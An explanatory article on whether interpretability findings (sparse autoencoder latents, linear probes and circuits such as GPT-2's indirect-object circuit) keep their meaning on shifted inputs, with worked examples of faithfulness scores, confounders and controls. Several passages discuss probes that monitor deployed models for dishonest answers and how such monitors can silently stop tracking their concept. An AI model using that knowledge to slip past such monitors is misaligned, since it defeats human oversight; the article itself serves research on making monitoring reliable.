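# Do interpretability features and circuits keep their meaning on new kinds of input?

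## Features, probes, circuits and changed inputs

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of machine learning research that tries to explain what a trained neural network does in terms of its internal parts. Researchers look for directions in the network's internal values that correspond to concepts, and for small groups of components that carry out a task. They run the network on a collection of inputs, called the discovery data, and describe what they find, for example that a direction represents French text or that certain components pick out a name. People then rely on these descriptions for other inputs. Inputs that come from a different distribution than the discovery data, such as another language or much longer conversations, are called shifted data. The way researchers arrive at a description does not guarantee that it still holds on shifted data.

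Most of the work concerns language models that use the transformer architecture.

### Inside a transformer

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. At each token position it keeps a vector, which is a long list of numbers. The numbers it computes on a given input are its activations, while its weights stay the same on every input once training has ended. Nearly all the explanations discussed below describe activations, and researchers see activations only for the inputs they run.

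The vector at each position begins as an encoding of the token and its place in the text. Every layer then computes something from the vector and adds the result back in. At any depth, therefore, the vector equals the initial encoding plus the outputs of all the components so far, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, sets out. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Two kinds of component add to it:

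- An attention head moves information between positions. It assigns weights to the current position and the earlier ones (it "attends" to them) and copies in a weighted mixture of what they hold.
- A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, transforms the vector at the current position only.

After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into logits, one score for each token in its vocabulary. A token with a higher logit is more likely to come next. Because the model adds its components' outputs together, a researcher can isolate what a single head contributed to a prediction without understanding the whole network. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, treat this additivity as the property that makes circuit analysis practical.

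### Concepts as directions

A neuron, meaning a single number in a layer, typically responds to several unrelated things rather than standing for one concept. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network has to represent many more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads them over overlapping combinations of neurons. The working assumption in the field is that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. If h is the activation vector and v is a vector of length one in that direction, the product v · h measures how far h extends along v, and so how strongly the concept is present. In the classic example from word vectors, "king" minus "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman", as if a single direction represented gender.

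The strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, that every concept a network uses is a direction, is false because some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak form, that some concepts are directions, is hard to refute. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, argue that such a claim is well defined only once someone specifies the model, the place in the model, the exact definition of the concept and the evaluation dataset.

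Two of their examples show why the last two items belong on the list. GloVe, a set of word vectors from 2014, reportedly solved 75% of the king-and-queen type analogies in one test but under 30% in a larger test. OthelloGPT is a small transformer trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Linear classifiers recovered which squares held black or white stones with only 62–75% accuracy, but accuracy rose to 99% when the researchers redefined the concept as "mine" against "yours". The directions representing the stones were already in the model, but the first description of them was wrong.

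### Sparse autoencoders

If concepts are directions, someone has to find the directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does so without labels. It is a small separate network, trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. In the form that Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give in their primer, with small simplifications, it has an encoder and a decoder:

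z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here h is an activation vector from the model, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of z is the activation value of one latent. Each column of the matrix W_dec is one latent's direction, and the columns together form the dictionary. The second equation multiplies each active latent's direction by its activation value, then adds the results and a constant to get ĥ, which should be close to h. Dictionaries are large. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used 64 times as many latents as h has entries.

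Training adjusts the matrices to make this loss small, on average over a sample of activations:

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term shrinks as the reconstruction gets closer to the original. The second is the sum of the latents' activation values, and penalising it pushes most of them to exactly zero. λ sets how much reconstruction accuracy to give up for sparsity. A common variant, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the K largest values.

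Neither term in the loss measures whether a latent means anything to a person or whether the model uses its direction. Because the loss is an average, a direction that matters only on very rare text contributes almost nothing to it. After training, a person or, more often, another language model reads the texts on which a latent is most active and proposes a label, such as "Byzantine Empire". The label therefore depends on which texts were available. The part of the activation that the dictionary cannot express is the error term, ε = h − ĥ. In the SAEs that Marks and colleagues trained on Pythia-70M, a small open language model, this error accounted for 1–15% of the variance of the activations.

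### Linear probes and AUROC

A probe starts from the other end, with a concept that the researcher already has in mind. The researcher collects examples that have some property and examples that lack it, records the activations, and trains a simple classifier on them. For a linear probe the score is

s(h) = w · h + b

and training chooses the direction w and the offset b so that positive examples score high and negative ones low. Sawant and Krejčí point to the main limit of the method: a probe can detect that information is present without showing how the model uses it, or that it does. There is also a trap in the data. If all the dishonest answers in the training set happen to be longer than the honest ones, a direction that tracks length will separate them perfectly well, and training has no reason to prefer another.

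Researchers usually grade a probe, or any other detector, by its AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. If two positives score 0.9 and 0.4 and two negatives score 0.6 and 0.1, the positive scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5. An AUROC of 0 means that the detector orders every pair the wrong way round, so flipping the sign of its scores would make it perfect.

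AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If all the scores rise on new inputs, AUROC can stay the same while an alarm with a fixed threshold goes off constantly.

### A circuit for finding the indirect object

Latents and probes concern what a model represents, while circuits concern how it computes. A circuit is a subset of the model's components and connections that is claimed to carry out a given task. The best-studied case comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which examines how GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, performs indirect object identification (IOI). In this task, the model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary".

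The authors built their sentences from 15 templates, filling in random names, places and objects. They scored the model by its logit difference, which is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other one. Over 100,000 examples this averaged 3.56, and the model preferred the correct name 99.3% of the time. Three steps suffice to solve the task:

1. Find all the names so far (Mary, John, John).
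2. Discard any name that occurs twice (John).
3. Output the one that remains (Mary).

Wang and colleagues reported 26 attention heads, in seven classes, that together implement something close to this.

| Class of head | What it does in the example |
|---|---|
| Previous Token | Copies information about the first "John" to the token just after it |
| Duplicate Token | At the second "John", attends to the first and signals where the repeated name stood |
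| Induction | Produces the same signal by another route, using the output of the Previous Token heads |
| S-Inhibition | At the end of the sentence, passes the signal on, so that later heads attend less to "John" |
| Name Mover | Attends to "Mary" and copies the name into the prediction |
| Negative Name Mover | Lowers the score of the name it attends to |
| Backup Name Mover | Copies the name if the Name Movers stop working |

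To find these heads, the researchers worked backwards from the logits. They replaced one head's direct contribution with its contribution on a sentence with three unrelated names, and checked whether the logit difference dropped. After finding the Name Movers this way, they looked for heads that influence where the Name Movers attend, and continued back towards the input. They also tested the description of each class separately. If a Name Mover copies names in general, feeding it any name should put that name near the top of the predictions. For all three Name Movers, the name was in the top five more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

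The researchers found the Backup Name Movers by accident. When they disabled all three Name Movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because eight other heads changed their behavior and compensated. They suspect that the cause is dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network. So some heads' roles depended on what the rest of the network was doing, even when the sentences stayed the same. The study covers 15 templates, and further tests are needed to show whether the same circuit accounts for other versions of the task.

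### Ablation and interchange intervention

Disabling a component is called ablation. The researcher runs the model on an input, overwrites one internal value, lets everything downstream recompute, and sees how the output changes. The result depends on the replacement value.

Setting a component's output to zero is the simplest choice, but zero is arbitrary, and later components may rely on the usual average. Mean ablation substitutes the component's average over a reference set, and resample ablation substitutes its value on one other input. Wang and colleagues used means over sentences with the same templates but three different names. This removes information that varies across the reference set, such as which name appears twice, and keeps what is constant, such as the fact that a name should come next. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are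 Not Robust*, conclude that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. Zero ablation is appropriate if the circuit is meant to include the components that determine that a name comes next, and mean ablation if that is taken for granted.

An interchange intervention uses the same procedure for a stricter test. The researcher starts with a hypothesis about what an internal value represents, predicts the exact output, and then copies that value from a run on one input into a run on another. *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), gives the example of addition. On "17+25=" the units add up to 12, so a one carries over and the answer is 42. On "30+47=" nothing carries. If some direction in the model holds the carried digit, then copying its value from the second sum into the first should make the model answer 32.

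The score is the share of such pairs on which the model's output matches the hypothesis's prediction. For the carried digit in Llama-3.1 8B, a mid-sized open model from Meta, the best method reached 65% at the best layer. This result gives the hypothesis some support but falls well short of showing that the model adds the way schoolchildren do.

### The faithfulness score

How much of a behaviour does a circuit account for? The usual answer is a faithfulness score. Marks and colleagues use a form that several later papers have adopted:

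f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

Here m is a measure of the behaviour, such as the logit difference, averaged over a dataset. G is the full model, C is the model with everything outside the circuit ablated, and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. ∅ is included because a fully ablated model may still favour one answer, and that bias should not be counted as the circuit's effect.

Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 3.5, the empty circuit 0.5 and the circuit 2.9. Then f = (2.9 − 0.5) / (3.5 − 0.5) = 0.8, so the circuit recovers 80% of the effect. If the circuit had scored 4.1, f would be 1.2. f exceeds 1 when the circuit leaves out components that reduce the logit difference, such as the Negative Name Movers. A circuit that scored 0.2 would have f = −0.1 because it does worse at the task than the empty circuit.

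The target for faithfulness is 1, so a very high score is as much a failure as a low one. In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024), circuits in Pythia-70M scored 0.20 and 3.48 on two kinds of sentence with misleading openings.

Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit achieved 87% of the full model's performance. They divided the circuit's score, m(C), by the full model's score, m(G), without subtracting the empty circuit's score from either, so a negative result would mean that the circuit ranks the wrong name above the right one. Miller and colleagues retested the same circuit with other reasonable choices (connections instead of whole heads, resampled values instead of means, all token positions instead of selected ones) and got scores ranging from below 0% to well above 100%.

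Scores on individual prompts also vary a good deal, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, attribute these outliers mainly to prompts on which the full model shows little of the behaviour. The score's denominator is then close to zero, which inflates the score. The same can happen on shifted data. If the model no longer does the task there, f is nearly meaningless, so it makes sense to check m(G) before interpreting f.

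### Every one of these objects comes from a sample

SAE directions, probe directions and circuits are all estimated from data, so they vary even when the kind of input stays the same. An SAE's directions minimise a loss over a collected set of activations, and a probe's direction separates a set of labelled examples. A circuit consists of the components that mattered most, on average, over a set of prompts. It also depends on the choice of replacement values, which usually come from a dataset too.

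In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) measured how much circuits change when the dataset is resampled. They drew 100 resampled versions of each dataset, ran the whole discovery procedure on each, and compared the circuits by dividing the number of connections two circuits share by the number that appear in either. Across three models and three tasks, including IOI, the average overlap was 0.56, where 1 means identical circuits. They tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. Approximate scoring methods cause only part of the variation. When they computed the effect of single connections in GPT-2 small exactly, it still varied from one input to the next, often by about half its average size.

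The features an SAE learns depend on more than its training data. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in their random seed. For an SAE with 131,000 latents, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. They recommend treating an SAE's dictionary as a useful way to decompose the activations, not as a list of the features the model truly uses. According to *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), more data makes the features more reproducible, but good reconstruction takes much less data than reproducible features do. An SAE that passes the usual quality checks may therefore still have a rather arbitrary dictionary.

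Researchers can sometimes predict that part of an explanation will not carry over to new inputs. Marks and colleagues noticed that components in the earliest layers mostly handle particular tokens. Their held-out sentences contained different tokens, so they had no reason to expect the early part of a circuit to work on those sentences, and they measured faithfulness only from layer 2 onwards. This was sensible, but it means their scores describe only the later part of the circuit. In other cases, the explanation was wrong about the model from the start and only looked right on the data used to find it. Researchers call this an interpretability illusion.

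This matters because people want to use these objects on data other than the data they came from. Wang and colleagues list better prediction of behaviour outside the familiar distribution among the reasons for doing this research, and the practical proposals depend on it. A monitor is a probe or a latent that runs alongside a deployed model and raises a flag when, for instance, the activations look like those of a dishonest answer. In an audit, investigators use latents or circuits to look for unwanted behaviour that ordinary testing has missed. Both are meant for inputs that nobody has studied, since people would have little need for the tool on inputs they had already examined and labelled. Méloux and colleagues warn that unstable explanations can produce unjustified confidence in a model's safety. For example, if a monitor's score stays below its threshold on unfamiliar text, the model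 may be behaving well, or the direction may have stopped tracking what its label describes.

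## Deciding what must stay the same and on which inputs

Saying that a latent "keeps its meaning" on new inputs can amount to four different claims. Take a latent that a researcher found on English restaurant reviews and labelled "complaint". On French reviews, each of the following may be true or false:

- Detection: the latent is active exactly when the text is a complaint.
- Readout: complaints still score higher than other texts along the latent's direction, even if the best cut-off has moved.
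- Effect: changing the latent's value changes the model's output in the same way as before.
- Algorithm: the same parts of the model carry out the same steps.

A small made-up model shows how these can differ. It represents complaints with a single number x, computed from the whole review. On English reviews, x is 0 for praise and 2 for a complaint. The latent is active when x exceeds 1, and a later layer adds x/2 to the logit of "sorry" as the first word of a reply.

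| What happens on French reviews | Detection | Readout | Effect | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x is 3 for praise and 5 for a complaint | fails | holds | holds | holds |
| x is 0 and 2 as before, but later layers ignore it and use another number | holds | holds | fails | fails |
| x is 0 and 2 as before, but only because the model looks for the word "refund", which all the complaints in the sample happen to contain | holds | holds | holds | fails |

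The model in the last row passes every test limited to x and what depends on it, but it would go wrong on a review that thanks the restaurant for a quick refund. So the algorithm claim is the hardest to test, but it is also the one that would justify predictions about reviews nobody has collected.

A circuit's algorithm can also stay the same while its components change. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite earlier findings that the algorithm stayed fairly constant across training and model size even when different components carried it out. Whether that counts as "the same circuit" depends on the purpose. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, asks the question about different models and lists five ways in which two circuits can match: their function, their position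 in the network, when they develop in training, their relations to other components, and their location in weight space. He treats function as the minimum. Within a single model the weights are fixed, so new inputs can change only what a component does and which other components it works with, and these are the two matches to check.

A probe's AUROC can support a claim about readout, but a claim about effect needs an intervention. Under the working definition in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026), an interpretable SAE feature must reliably respond to a concept in the input, and manipulating the feature must change that concept in the output. Published claims are often looser than this. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) annotated 186 claims from 50 papers and found that roughly half could be read as asserting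 more than the method had established. One common pattern was generalising from a single distribution of inputs.

Even the right kind of evidence can mislead once the inputs change. For the effect claim, *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives a necessity score, the share of performance that disappears when a researcher ablates a set of components S:

Necessity = 1 − (average performance with S ablated) / (average performance of the full model)

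If ablating S cuts a logit difference from 4 to 1 in English but only from 4 to 3 in French, the scores are 0.75 and 0.25. The model may rely on S less in French, or backup components may compensate more for its loss there. Hu and colleagues note that the amount of this self-repair varies from input to input.

### From a good score to trust on new inputs

People who rely on an explanation outside its discovery data are making an argument like this one, usually without spelling it out:

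1. The explanation scores well on the discovery data.
2. An explanation that scores well there is right about the model.
3. The model computes in the same way on the shifted data.
4. The fitted parts of the explanation, such as thresholds, directions and replacement values, still suit the activations there.
5. So the explanation holds on the shifted data.

Premise 2 can fail even before anyone changes the inputs, though premises 3 and 4 are more obviously open to doubt. One reason is that a circuit with a higher faithfulness score can be worse at reproducing the intact model's behaviour on held-out inputs. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) constructs pairs of equally large circuits in which this happens. It can happen because the components left in a circuit receive inputs unlike those they get in the intact model. Another reason is that claims about a circuit can depend on the analyst's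 choices. In *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), two defensible ways of analysing the same model on the same task led to different claims about the circuit in 73% of pairs. The most common claim placed the behaviour in the early layers, and the next most common placed it in the late layers.

More fundamentally, many explanations can get a perfect score. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data and assumptions leave only one possible value for it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether mechanistic explanations are identifiable. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to enumerate its circuits and search widely for interpretations.

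They ran every possible circuit on its own and found 85 that made no errors. For each of these, they looked for ways to interpret every neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that matched its activations. They found about 536 interpretations per circuit on average, and more than 45,000 in total.

They then worked in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for neurons that implement it. They counted a match only if every interchange intervention produced the output the algorithm predicts. They tried just two algorithms on this network and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each. So even a perfect interchange score, a much stricter standard than a probe's accuracy, did not show which algorithm the network was using.

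The median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates. This gives some support to the objection that a large language model might have fewer alternative explanations because it has to do many things with the same weights. However, nobody has shown that the problem disappears with scale, and there is evidence that it doesn't. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that circuits with little overlap can be faithful to the same behaviour in a language model. There are so many subsets of connections that some must give almost the same final result, and a small difference does not change the answer if the model scores that answer clearly above the others.

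Having many explanations of a language model matters because two of them may agree on the discovery data and disagree on other inputs. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which Méloux and colleagues mention, posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions, so a physicist can use either. Méloux and colleagues also discuss a pragmatic view, on which an explanation only has to be useful for predicting and controlling the model. Joshi and colleagues raise essentially the same problem of disagreement in reply to the pragmatists. They argue that success on a test task is evidence about the real task only if it rules out explanations that would pass the test task and fail the real one.

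This seems right, and it also shows that transfer does not require a unique explanation. The explanations not yet ruled out only need to agree about the shifted inputs, on whichever of the four claims is in question. XOR has only four combinations of inputs, and the 85 circuits agree on all of them. But the 15 templates for the indirect object task leave almost all English sentences untested.

Researchers seldom state their assumptions here. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, list typical hidden assumptions: that a circuit includes every relevant pathway, that patching does not activate dormant ones, and that an SAE recovers the model's own features rather than another set that fits equally well. None of the ten papers they audited had a section on such assumptions. Neither did any of a further 30, although coders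 judged those only from abstracts and basic details. The samples were not random, so we can't infer from them how common the omission is across the field.

### Three diagnoses

When an explanation fails on shifted data, the remedy depends on the cause. If the description was wrong from the start, better discovery data would help. If the fitted tool no longer suits the activations, refitting it would help, but if the model now computes something in a different way, only a new explanation would.

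A wrong description usually comes from two properties that went together in the discovery data. Psychologists study this under the name of construct validity. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) sets out the modern form of the idea, in which validity is not a property of a test but an argument for one interpretation of its scores. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, applies it to probes with a simple example. Let T be 1 if a review praises the service and 0 otherwise, let N be the same for the food, and compare two scores:

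s₁ = T

s₂ = T + 0.5 N

The values of s₂ are 1 or 1.5 when the service is good and 0 or 0.5 when it is bad. Both scores therefore rank every good-service review above every bad-service one, and both have an AUROC of 1. But s₂ also changes when only the food changes. If the food and the service are always good or bad together, the data cannot show that s₂ depends on the food. Joshi and colleagues similarly point out that testing whether sentiment and topic vary independently requires cases in which one changes and the other does not.

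The first row of the table above shows an outdated fit, where the distinction between praise and complaint is intact but the threshold is in the wrong place. Small changes in presentation may be enough to cause this. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports tests of 27 pretrained SAEs, for models from GPT-2 to Llama 3.1, on 1,000 English prompts. Changing the surrounding context, presentation, punctuation or individual words systematically shifted the activity of certain latents, and the pattern persisted on held-out variants. These shifts do not establish that the fit is outdated, because a latent that responds to punctuation may instead have had the wrong label all along.

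Showing that a model's computation has changed is harder than it looks. Wu and colleagues extracted a separate circuit for each of 1,000 sentences on which GPT-2 small had to make a verb agree with its subject. The circuits fell into two groups according to sentence template, with heavy overlap within each group and almost none between them. They conclude that different templates activate different circuits, and that a complete circuit for a task may be impossible to find because there is no limit to the number of templates.

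But different circuits can perform the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used a task in which a model sees a sequence such as A B C D, later sees A B C again and has to produce D. They kept the task fixed and varied how common the tokens were in the training text. They extracted 75 circuits across five Pythia models. The circuits for rare and common tokens looked different, but connections that seemed specific to one frequency band also helped on the others. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The researchers could also swap internal values between bands by interchange intervention. They suggest that the discovery algorithm picks one of many equivalent circuits, and that slight differences in the data determine which one.

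The two results do not contradict each other, because one concerns a change of template and the other a change in token frequency. But low overlap alone cannot establish Wu and colleagues' stronger reading, which would require showing that a circuit from one group of templates fails on the other.

### Choosing the inputs

Explanations that agree on one set of inputs may disagree on another, so the choice of new inputs determines which errors we can find. Four kinds of change to the inputs are useful, and they test different claims.

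- Topic, language or format. The concept stays the same while the wording and setting change, as from restaurant reviews to medical letters, or from prose to bullet points. This mainly tests detection and readout.
- New combinations of known parts. If food and service nearly always matched in the discovery data, use reviews in which they don't. Each part is familiar, so a failure here points more strongly to a wrong description than a failure on French text would.
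- Greater length or depth. Here the task itself grows: more digits in a sum, more clauses inside clauses, more names in a sentence. This is a good test of the algorithm claim because an algorithm makes definite predictions about larger cases. If a sentence mentions Mary, John, Anna and John again, the three-step procedure for the indirect object task gives no answer, because discarding John leaves two names. If the model still has a clear preference, it must be using something that the description leaves out.
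- Longer context. The task stays the same size but comes after thousands of other tokens. An attention head's weights always add up to one, so every extra position can draw attention away from the word the head needs.

Which of these matter depends on where people will use the explanation. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (Sanchez and Yu, 2026) proposes five tiers of evidence for interpretability methods, one of which, "scope transferability", concerns new datasets and domains. Sanchez and Yu observe that researchers often validate such methods on only a handful of very specific examples. They ask researchers to test on dozens of diverse tasks, state where the method applies, and document which population of inputs the examples represent. Documenting the population seems reasonable for a single latent or circuit too, even if dozens of tasks would be excessive. For example,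 researchers should test a monitor for customer emails on customer emails, including angry and badly spelled ones.

Failures on realistic inputs are hard to diagnose because several properties often change at once. Real French forum posts, for example, differ from English reviews in language, topic, format and length. A sensible compromise is to measure the overall drop in performance on realistic inputs, then change one property at a time to find the cause. Detecting rare failures takes far more examples than detecting common ones.

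### The controls

Suppose a researcher trains a probe to detect dishonest answers to trivia questions, and its AUROC is 0.95 on trivia questions but 0.70 on medical questions. Several controls can narrow down the reason for the drop.

The first check is whether the model still shows the behaviour being explained. A model that lied on the original inputs may give false answers to medical questions by mistake. The examples labelled dishonest would then be honest errors, and the lower AUROC would not be evidence against the probe. For a circuit, the equivalent check is the full model's score on the task. A normal score shows that the behaviour has not disappeared, but the model may be producing it through a different computation.

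Resampling estimates how much of the drop is noise. The researcher draws new samples from the trivia data with replacement, trains a probe on each, and scores every probe on the medical questions. If the scores range from 0.66 to 0.93, the original probe may have scored low only because of the sample it was trained on. A narrow range rules out that explanation but doesn't rule out any of the three diagnoses. The researcher also needs to resample the medical questions, because the test score depends on which questions are included.

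For circuits, the noise from resampling can be larger than the apparent effect of changing the inputs. In a study of circuit stability, Méloux and colleagues found an average overlap of 0.56 between circuits from resamples of a single dataset, compared with 0.79 for newly generated datasets and 0.80 for paraphrased prompts. The last two figures alone are therefore not good evidence that a circuit changes with the wording.

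Researchers can use matched pairs to test whether a probe's description is wrong. They edit a text so that only the suspected confounder changes, for example by making an honest answer longer, and check whether the score changes. It makes sense to start with the discovery data. If a dishonesty probe was found on trivia questions and its score rises with answer length even there, it never measured dishonesty alone, and the error can be explained without a shift in inputs.

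Klein ran this control on probes in two mid-sized models. One group of probes learned to detect sentiment about service from restaurant reviews in which sentiment about food and service agreed 90% of the time. In Qwen2.5-7B, flipping only the sentiment about food moved the "service" score by 54% to 83% of the gap between the scores for bad and good service, even among probes with statistically equivalent AUROCs. Any edit might change a score slightly, so Klein used placebo edits, which replaced neutral words with synonyms, for comparison. These had little effect across the study.

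The correlation in the training data caused most of this. Amazon reviewers refer to themselves about equally often in good and bad reviews, but when Klein selected training examples in which first-person wording went with bad reviews, the probes learned that correlation. Balancing the training data removed most of the systematic effect. Some of it remained in the restaurant reviews, apparently because the model's own directions for food and service lie close together, which balancing the data can't fix.

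Creating edited pairs is laborious. Klein found an easier safeguard, which is to choose the candidate probe that does best on development examples where the two properties disagree. For the restaurant reviews in Qwen, this lowered the average shift only from 69% to 54% and reduced AUROC by about 0.01. Matched pairs rule out a wrong description only for the confounder that someone thought to test. Edits may also change more than intended, and two language models that Klein used as judges both accepted only 41% of the restaurant pairs.

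Refitting shows how well any tool of the same kind could do. The researcher trains a new probe on some of the medical questions and tests it on the rest. If it reaches 0.94, the model still carries the information in a readable form, so missing information cannot explain the drop. The old probe was either badly fitted to the new data or wrong from the start, and the matched pairs help the researcher tell which. If the new probe reaches only 0.71, an outdated fit is not the main problem. The model may represent dishonesty differently here, or medical lies may be harder to detect with a linear probe. Too few training examples would produce the same result, so the researcher can check whether the score is still rising as examples are added.

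A refitted probe that performs well may have found a new confounder, so it should be tested on the matched pairs like the old one. Even if its direction differs from the old probe's, the model may not have changed how it represents the concept. Joshi and colleagues point out that a concept may occupy several dimensions, and probes trained on different data may each pick out a different direction among them. Refitting is harder for latents, because a newly trained dictionary may not contain a counterpart of the old latent.

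To test a circuit, a researcher can rerun the discovery procedure on the shifted data and score the original and new circuits on both datasets. If each circuit works about as well on the other's data, there is little reason to think the model computes differently. The test must keep only the connections that the discovery procedure selected. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that keeping all outgoing connections of the selected components inflated accuracy by up to 85 percentage points, which hid the differences between circuits.

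A test that finds no difference also needs to be shown to detect one where it exists. Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. In six of these models, ablation confirmed that the two rules used different groups of components, and the same transfer tests detected the difference. Without this positive control, their main result could have been due simply to insensitive tests.

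## Components that do different jobs on different inputs

A description can fail on new inputs even when there is no confounder behind it, because the component may have a second job that rarely came up in the discovery data. One neuron in a small language model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Someone who studied it only on web-server logs would reasonably label it "HTTP requests". Researchers call such a component polysemantic, and polysemantic reuse means that it does unrelated jobs on different inputs. When the inputs shift, the model works exactly as before, but the component may now mostly do a job that nobody described.

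### How a rare second job becomes the main one

Take a latent that fires (has an activation above zero) on 90% of the texts that contain concept A, on 90% of those that contain an unrelated concept B, and on nothing else. No text contains both. A researcher labels the latent "A". The precision of that label is the share of firings that really come from A. If a and b are the shares of texts that contain A and B, then

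precision = 0.9a / (0.9a + 0.9b) = a / (a + b)

| | Discovery data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Texts with A | 5% | 1% |
| Texts with B | 0.05% | 5% |
| Firings on A per 10,000 texts | 450 | 90 |
| Firings on B per 10,000 texts | 4.5 | 450 |
| Precision of the label "A" | 99% | 17% |

Precision falls sharply even though no weight in the model or the SAE has changed. Two other common checks, recall and AUROC, would hardly reveal the problem. The latent still fires on 90% of the texts with A. If each text scores 1 when the latent fires and 0 otherwise, the AUROC for detecting A falls only from 0.95 to 0.93, because most texts contain neither concept and the latent stays inactive on them.

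Reading examples from the discovery data may not help either. Only about one firing in a hundred comes from B, so a random sample of ten firings includes no B about 90% of the time, and a sample of a hundred includes none 37% of the time. If the latent also responds more weakly to B than to A, a list of its strongest activations may never include B.

### Superposition as a cause

Superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, can give one component two jobs. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) shows how this happens in a very small network. The toy network receives n features as a vector x, squeezes them into a smaller number m of hidden values, and tries to restore them:

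h = Wx

y = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction that represents one feature. The entry of WᵀW in row i and column j is the dot product of the directions for features i and j, so it measures how much feature j leaks into the reading for feature i. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) explains that the directions can all be at right angles, with no leakage, as long as the network represents at most m features. If it represents more than m, some directions have to overlap.

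With two hidden values and five features, for instance, a network can space the feature directions evenly around a circle, 72° apart. The dot product of two neighbours is then cos 72°, or about 0.31. If feature B has strength 1 and its neighbour A is absent, the reading for A is 0.31. Adding an offset of −0.4 and applying ReLU reduces this to zero. But if B has strength 2, or if both of A's neighbours are present at strength 1, the reading is 0.62 and the network outputs 0.22 for A even though A is absent. Representing five features with two values is worth these errors if such inputs are rare in training, but they may not be rare in shifted data.

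A shortage of dimensions also produces polysemantic neurons. Five directions have to share two neurons, so each neuron takes part in several features. *Toy Models of Superposition* reports that polysemantic neurons and neurons representing a single feature can occur in the same layer, as they do in real networks, but says the detailed geometry is much less likely to carry over to real networks. Polysemantic neurons can also arise incidentally, from noise or from a penalty that favours sparse activations, according to work by Lecomte and colleagues cited in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025).

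### One abstract job or two unrelated ones

A component that activates on very different inputs may still do the same job on all of them. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) describes a latent that matches the attributes "yellow head", "yellow crown" and "yellow throat". This latent could be polysemantic, or it could just represent yellow.

We can tell whether a component does one job or several by looking for a single description that predicts both when it is active and what it does. Joining cases with "or" makes such a description too easy to find. For example, "edible cookies or browser cookies" fits a latent that responds to both, but it only lists what the researcher has already seen. "Yellow" also predicts that a latent will fire on a yellow wing, even if the researcher has only seen it fire on other yellow things. A fair test therefore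 checks the description in a context the researcher didn't use to write it.

### The BERT illusion

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that a neuron's apparent meaning can depend heavily on the choice of text. BERT is a 2018 Google model that turns text into vectors. The researchers took one vector of 768 numbers per sentence from its final layer and read the sentences that activated a given neuron most. Among questions from the website Quora, the top sentences for neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. Among Wikipedia passages, they began with a date and described an event. In novels, they described characters taking things out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase.

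Many other neurons behaved the same way. Annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether they were a neuron's top sentences or random ones. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the top-sentence sets, compared with 14% of the random sets. Across four text collections, each neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average.

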